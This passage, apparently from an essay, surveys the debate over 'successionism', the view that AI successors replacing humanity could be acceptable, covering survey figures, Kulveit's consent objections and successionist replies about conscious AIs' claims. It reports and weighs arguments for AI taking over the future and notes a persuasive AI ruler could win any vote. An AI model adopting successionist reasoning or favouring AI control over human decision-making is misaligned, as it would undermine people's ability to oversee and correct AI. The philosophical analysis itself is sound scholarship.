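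Andrew Critch, the researcher who popularised the name "successionism", recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction considered it morally acceptable for AI to cause it. About another 5 per cent had argued that it would be good. These figures rely on his memory of people he happened to meet. Coleman and colleagues found that few members of the general public thought extinction would be good, but their question did not mention successors. Someone who considers an empty world terrible but a world of happy machines wonderful could therefore have answered either way.

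Research on the wider debate about AI suggests that more information would not settle the dispute over successors. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. In 209 conclusions about existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what would happen and what would cause it. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Successionists and their opponents, by contrast, can agree about every forecast and still disagree. Their dispute looks more like the guests' disagreement about artificial companions, in which definitions and values played a much larger part.

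### Who would be entitled to decide

Even if the successors were certain to be better, somebody would still need the authority to hand the world over to them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once said that if he were not involved himself, he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime.

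Kulveit gives three reasons why nobody has this authority. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. People alive now have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. Succession would also betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get us here, an idea Kaczmarek and Beard had developed at length.

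The first reason is a strong objection to any plan to impose succession. A majority vote would not justify such a plan, because a majority has no right to have the minority killed, or to forbid them to have children, so that better beings can take over. Roughly three in ten people alive today are also under 18 and could not vote. Shiller's version avoids the objection because it is gradual and voluntary, but it would probably not end humanity.

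The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because under Finneron-Burns's contractualism people who never exist have no claims. If merely possible humans do have a claim to exist, it is hard to see why possible artificial minds should not have one too, and there could be many more of them. Kulveit's appeal to future people therefore helps him only if he can explain why possible humans count for more than possible artificial minds.

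Consent matters more for later generations, who would live with the decision. After a handover, children would be born into a world where humans no longer made the important choices. Every generation binds the next to some extent, for instance with constitutions and debts, but the next can usually change the arrangement. A permanent transfer of power would remove that ability. Making the transfer expire every 25 years unless people renewed it could preserve consent, but only if the vote were free, and a ruler far better than humans at persuasion could probably win any vote.

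Successionists reply that human control raises a problem of consent too. If conscious AIs exist and humans insist on ruling them forever, those AIs will live under an arrangement they never agreed to, and it could involve an enormous amount of suffering. This is a serious reason to give such minds a share in decisions that affect them, but it does not give them a claim to the whole future. It also does not apply before they exist, and a single company might be able to make the earlier choice to create them.

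Kulveit does not permanently rule out a handover. He thinks that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that if anyone makes the decision, it should be those wiser people of the future. Even an enthusiastic successionist might accept this if the only drawback were the delay, since Bostrom's comparison of safety and speed implies that a long delay loses little value. But if humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving a thousand-year wait, and a successionist who believed this would have a reason to hurry.
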